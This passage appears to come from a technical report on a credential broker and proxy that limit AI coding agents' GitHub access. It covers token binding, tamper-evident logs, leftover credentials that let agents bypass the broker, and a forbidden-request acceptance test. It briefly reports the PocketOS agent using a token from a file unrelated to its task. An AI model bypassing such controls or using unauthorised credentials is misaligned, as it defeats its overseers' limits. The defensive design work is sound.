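A company can't be sure that nobody will break into its broker, but it can limit beforehand what an intruder could do. The main protection is still an app without administrative permissions. If that app covers all forty repositories, an intruder could read them, push code and merge wherever no ruleset prevents it, but couldn't make any of them public. Proulx (2026) found in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* that someone with a maintainer's stolen account exposed 70 private repositories within minutes during the March attack.

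Hartman's split between the deciding program and the key-handling program protects the keys better than it protects the repositories. An intruder who can sign approvals in the deciding program can get any token the app's permissions allow, and one in the key-handling program doesn't need approvals.

Hartman's draft has the key-handling program fetch the stored key for each token and erase it from memory immediately afterwards. He accepts that an intruder could steal the key before the program erases it. A GitHub broker can avoid this exposure because it needs the app's private key only to sign short statements. The key can stay in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures while inside the broker but couldn't take the key.

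Hartman says the same design works as well on one laptop as in a large company. That seems optimistic, since someone who takes over the laptop controls both programs. Separating the programs helps most when they run on different machines and different people administer them.

### Binding a token to the agent's key

To bind tokens to the agent's key, Hartman uses a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires a fresh signature with every call:

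1. The agent generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the broker with its request.
2. The broker issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
3. For each call, the agent signs a short proof with its private key. The proof states the call's method and address, the time, and a number that the agent uses only once.
4. The server checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and compares the method and address with the call it has received. It refuses the call if the proof is old or if it has seen the number before.

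A thief who has only the token can't sign the proof. Okta, which sells identity software, supports such proofs for tokens that its customers' own services accept.

GitHub doesn't check such proofs, so a proxy has to. The agent holds a bound token for the proxy, and the proxy checks each proof before attaching the GitHub token.

Malware on the agent's machine can steal the private key along with the token, and a hijacked agent will sign a harmful call itself. The proof also doesn't cover the body of a call. All GraphQL calls have the same method and address, so a thief who copied a token and a fresh proof for a harmless query could attach them to a merge. The proxy prevents this only if it remembers the number in each proof and rejects repeats.

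### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

In October, the attacker used a stolen account to delete the workflow run records, which left investigators with less evidence, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A broker's log needs to be stored where neither the broker's credentials nor the agent's give permission to delete it.

Hartman's design lets both of the broker's programs add entries but gives neither the power to change or remove them. The storage accepts each entry once and doesn't allow replacements. Each entry also carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

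h(n) = H(entry(n), h(n − 1))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short value (a fingerprint) that changes if the text does. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to another system.

The chain protects old entries, but a compromised broker can write false new ones or leave some out, so the company should also compare the broker's log with GitHub's audit log. If GitHub records a push by the broker's app that has no matching entry in the broker's log, someone has used the app's key or a token outside the broker.

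Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person and contest it afterwards, and found few documented systems that reliably allow both. The billing agent's log should therefore include who set the task, which policy applied, what the agent asked for, and a hash of the token it received rather than the token itself. In March 2026 LiteLLM fixed a bug that had exposed callers' credentials in plain text to anyone with access to its logs.

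If a broker kept working without its log, an attacker would have a good reason to break the log first. In Hartman's draft, the broker therefore stops issuing new credentials if the log, the vault or either program fails. If only the approval service fails, the broker continues automatic approvals but refuses any request that needs a person's approval.

Because a broken log can stop every agent in the company, someone will want to switch the check off. The draft allows an emergency bypass if two people authorise it. The bypass still writes to the log and ends after 30 minutes by default. The time limit matters because an attack can come while a rule is relaxed. IT-Administrator reports that after March, LiteLLM let only an account tied to one office laptop publish releases. In the week of the October attack, the team had relaxed that rule so that two engineers could ship daily fixes.

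### Ways round a sound broker

None of this helps if the agent can reach GitHub without the broker. The PocketOS agent did something similar on Railway, with a token from a file unrelated to its task. Three kinds of leftover credential are common:

- A developer has logged in to GitHub through gh on the machine where the agent runs. If the agent runs under the developer's account, gh uses the saved login without asking.
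- The agent has a second tool, such as a connector for project management, with its own GitHub token. The agent never sees the token but can ask the tool to merge.
- Someone once made a personal token for a script, and it's still in a settings file or in the repository's history.

A team can search the agent's environment, under the account the agent uses, for the same secrets that attackers try to steal. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secret that the March malware looked for. According to Help Net Security, the October version took cloud keys, Git credentials, SSH keys, saved browser logins, command histories and the login files of coding agents such as Claude and Codex.

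It's also worth trying the front door. With the broker switched off, each of these commands should fail to find a working login:

```sh
gh auth status
ssh -T git@github.com
git ls-remote https://github.com/acme/broker-test
```

The first check looks for logins saved by gh, and the second for an SSH key that GitHub accepts. The third tries to list the branches of a private repository, and if it succeeds, git has a saved credential. None of the three detects a credential inside another tool, so somebody has to list the agent's tools and find out which account each one uses. The organisation's owners should also review the apps and keys with access to its repositories.

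Hartman suggests planting decoy credentials that no legitimate program would use. If anyone tries one, the company knows that something is searching the machine.

Searches miss things, so a network rule is a better safeguard. If the agent's environment can reach the proxy but not GitHub, a leftover token is useless there. Proxies have this advantage over minted tokens because an agent with a minted token needs a direct route to GitHub, and it can use any other token it finds over that route too. The rule has to cover SSH as well as ordinary web traffic. It doesn't cover a second tool that runs elsewhere, and Hartman concedes that such rules may not be feasible on shared development machines.

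### An acceptance test

A team should try the forbidden requests before it gives an agent access to the billing repository. It can create a private repository named broker-test that has the same app, rulesets and policy as billing but contains nothing of value. It also needs a second private repository where the app is installed.

A script, rather than the agent, should send the test requests. A well-behaved model might not try to delete a repository, and the test would then pass even if the broker allowed deletion.

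The team runs the test twice. In the first run, the script goes through the proxy, which should itself refuse requests 2, 4 and 6 to 10, as well as request 5 if it inspects the files in a push. In the second run, the script sends the requests straight to GitHub with the token the proxy would have attached. Without this run, a strict proxy could hide a dangerously broad token. The table lists the layer that should refuse each request in the second run, except for request 12, which goes to the broker both times.

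| | Request | Expected result | Layer that should refuse it | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push to the assigned branch, agent/test | Accepted | None | The token lacks "Contents" write, or a branch rule is too strict |
| 2 | Push to main | Refused | Ruleset | The ruleset is off or exempts the app |
| 3 | Open a pull request into main | Accepted | None | The token lacks "Pull requests" write |
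| 4 | Merge it before anyone approves it | Refused | Ruleset | main doesn't require approval, or the app can bypass the rule |
| 5 | Push a changed workflow file to agent/test | Refused | Token's permissions | The token has "Workflows" write |
| 6 | Reduce the ruleset's required approvals to zero | Refused | Token's permissions | The token has "Administration" write, so no ruleset is safe |
| 7 | Add a spare account as a collaborator | Refused | Token's permissions | The token has "Administration" write and can create access that outlasts it |
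| 8 | Delete the repository | Refused | Token's permissions | The token has "Administration" write, and no organisation setting blocks deletion |
| 9 | Read the second private repository | Refused | Token's list of repositories | The broker left the list out when it asked GitHub for the token |
| 10 | Merge through GraphQL before anyone approves | Refused | Ruleset | In the first run, the proxy checks only REST paths; in the second, the ruleset has the same fault as in request 4 |
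| 11 | Use one token after its task ends and another after an hour | Refused | GitHub | The broker didn't revoke the first token, or it issued a type that lasts longer |
| 12 | Ask the broker for "Administration" write | Refused | Broker's policy, then the app's permissions | The policy is too broad and the app has a permission it shouldn't |

A test request can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. GitHub returns "not found" both for a private repository that a token can't see and for a misspelt address, so a typing error in the script would look like a pass. To rule this out, the tester should send the same requests from an administrator's account and confirm that they work, leaving deletion until last. For requests 4 and 10, the pull request should have no conflicts or failed tests that would block it anyway. The tester should also check the repository after each refusal, since a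 request that returns an error may still have changed something.

Requests 4 and 10 need to be retried after a colleague approves the pull request. In the first run, the proxy should still refuse the merge. In the second, GitHub will accept it because the approval satisfies the ruleset. Without a proxy, the agent can merge any pull request a colleague has approved, and the team has to decide whether that is acceptable.

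The team should run the script from every program the agent can use. They should run it again whenever someone changes the policy, the app's permissions or the proxy, and perhaps weekly as well, because GitHub also changes its interfaces. They should add a request to the list whenever something unexpected happens.

### Measuring a broker in use

A broker that refused everything would pass ten of the twelve tests. To notice this failure in daily use, a team has to measure the harm refusals do as well as their benefit. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured both in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, for a proxy that checks an agent's calls and removes protected data from the answers. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two products companies use to track work.

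Agents restrained only by written instructions exposed protected data or made a forbidden change in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% with the proxy. The share of trials in which the agent did what the user asked also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But some of the work done without the proxy had involved a leak, and the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points with the proxy.

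The trials didn't test production write controls or human approval, so their figures can't predict how well a pull request broker would perform. Millstone and colleagues also assume that every relevant call passes through the proxy, which would be false if an agent could bypass it with leftover credentials. The trade-off probably still applies to a pull request broker.

Four measures cover most of what matters for a broker: attacks stopped, legitimate requests refused, delay, and approvals per task. Nobody can count real attacks reliably, because a successful one may look like ordinary work, so the team has to test the broker by sending forbidden requests itself. The figures below are invented and describe a month in which the company's agents carried out 500 tasks and sent 20,000 legitimate requests.

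| Measure | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 300 of 300 forbidden test requests | 100% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 60 of 20,000 | 0.3% |
| Tasks interrupted by those refusals | 40 of 500 | 8% |
| Delay from checking | 40 requests per task × 0.05 seconds | 2 seconds per task |
| Approvals | 100 in 500 tasks | 0.2 per task |
| Delay from approvals | 100 × 6 minutes ÷ 500 tasks | 72 seconds per task |

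The first result, 300 refusals without a failure, is compatible with a true failure rate of 1 in 100, by the rule used earlier for wrongful deletions. This estimate also assumes that attackers send the same kinds of request as the testers, but attackers look for kinds that nobody tested. The result is still useful as an alarm, because a single accepted request to delete a repository is enough reason to stop the agents and find out why.

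Each task makes about 40 requests, so a refusal rate of 0.3% interrupted one task in twelve or thirteen. Approvals cause far more delay than checking does. Halving the number of approvals would save 36 seconds per task, compared with one second from making the proxy twice as fast.

Suppose the team finds that 45 of the 60 refusals were attempts to read a shared date library, and that 70 of the 100 approvals were for the same library. It could change the policy to allow reading the library, provided that everyone who can read billing can already read it. If the next month's work were the same, refusals would fall to 15 and approvals to 30, and the average wait for approval would drop from 72 seconds per task to about 22. The team should then rerun the acceptance test, especially request 9, in case the new rule also gave access to other repositories.
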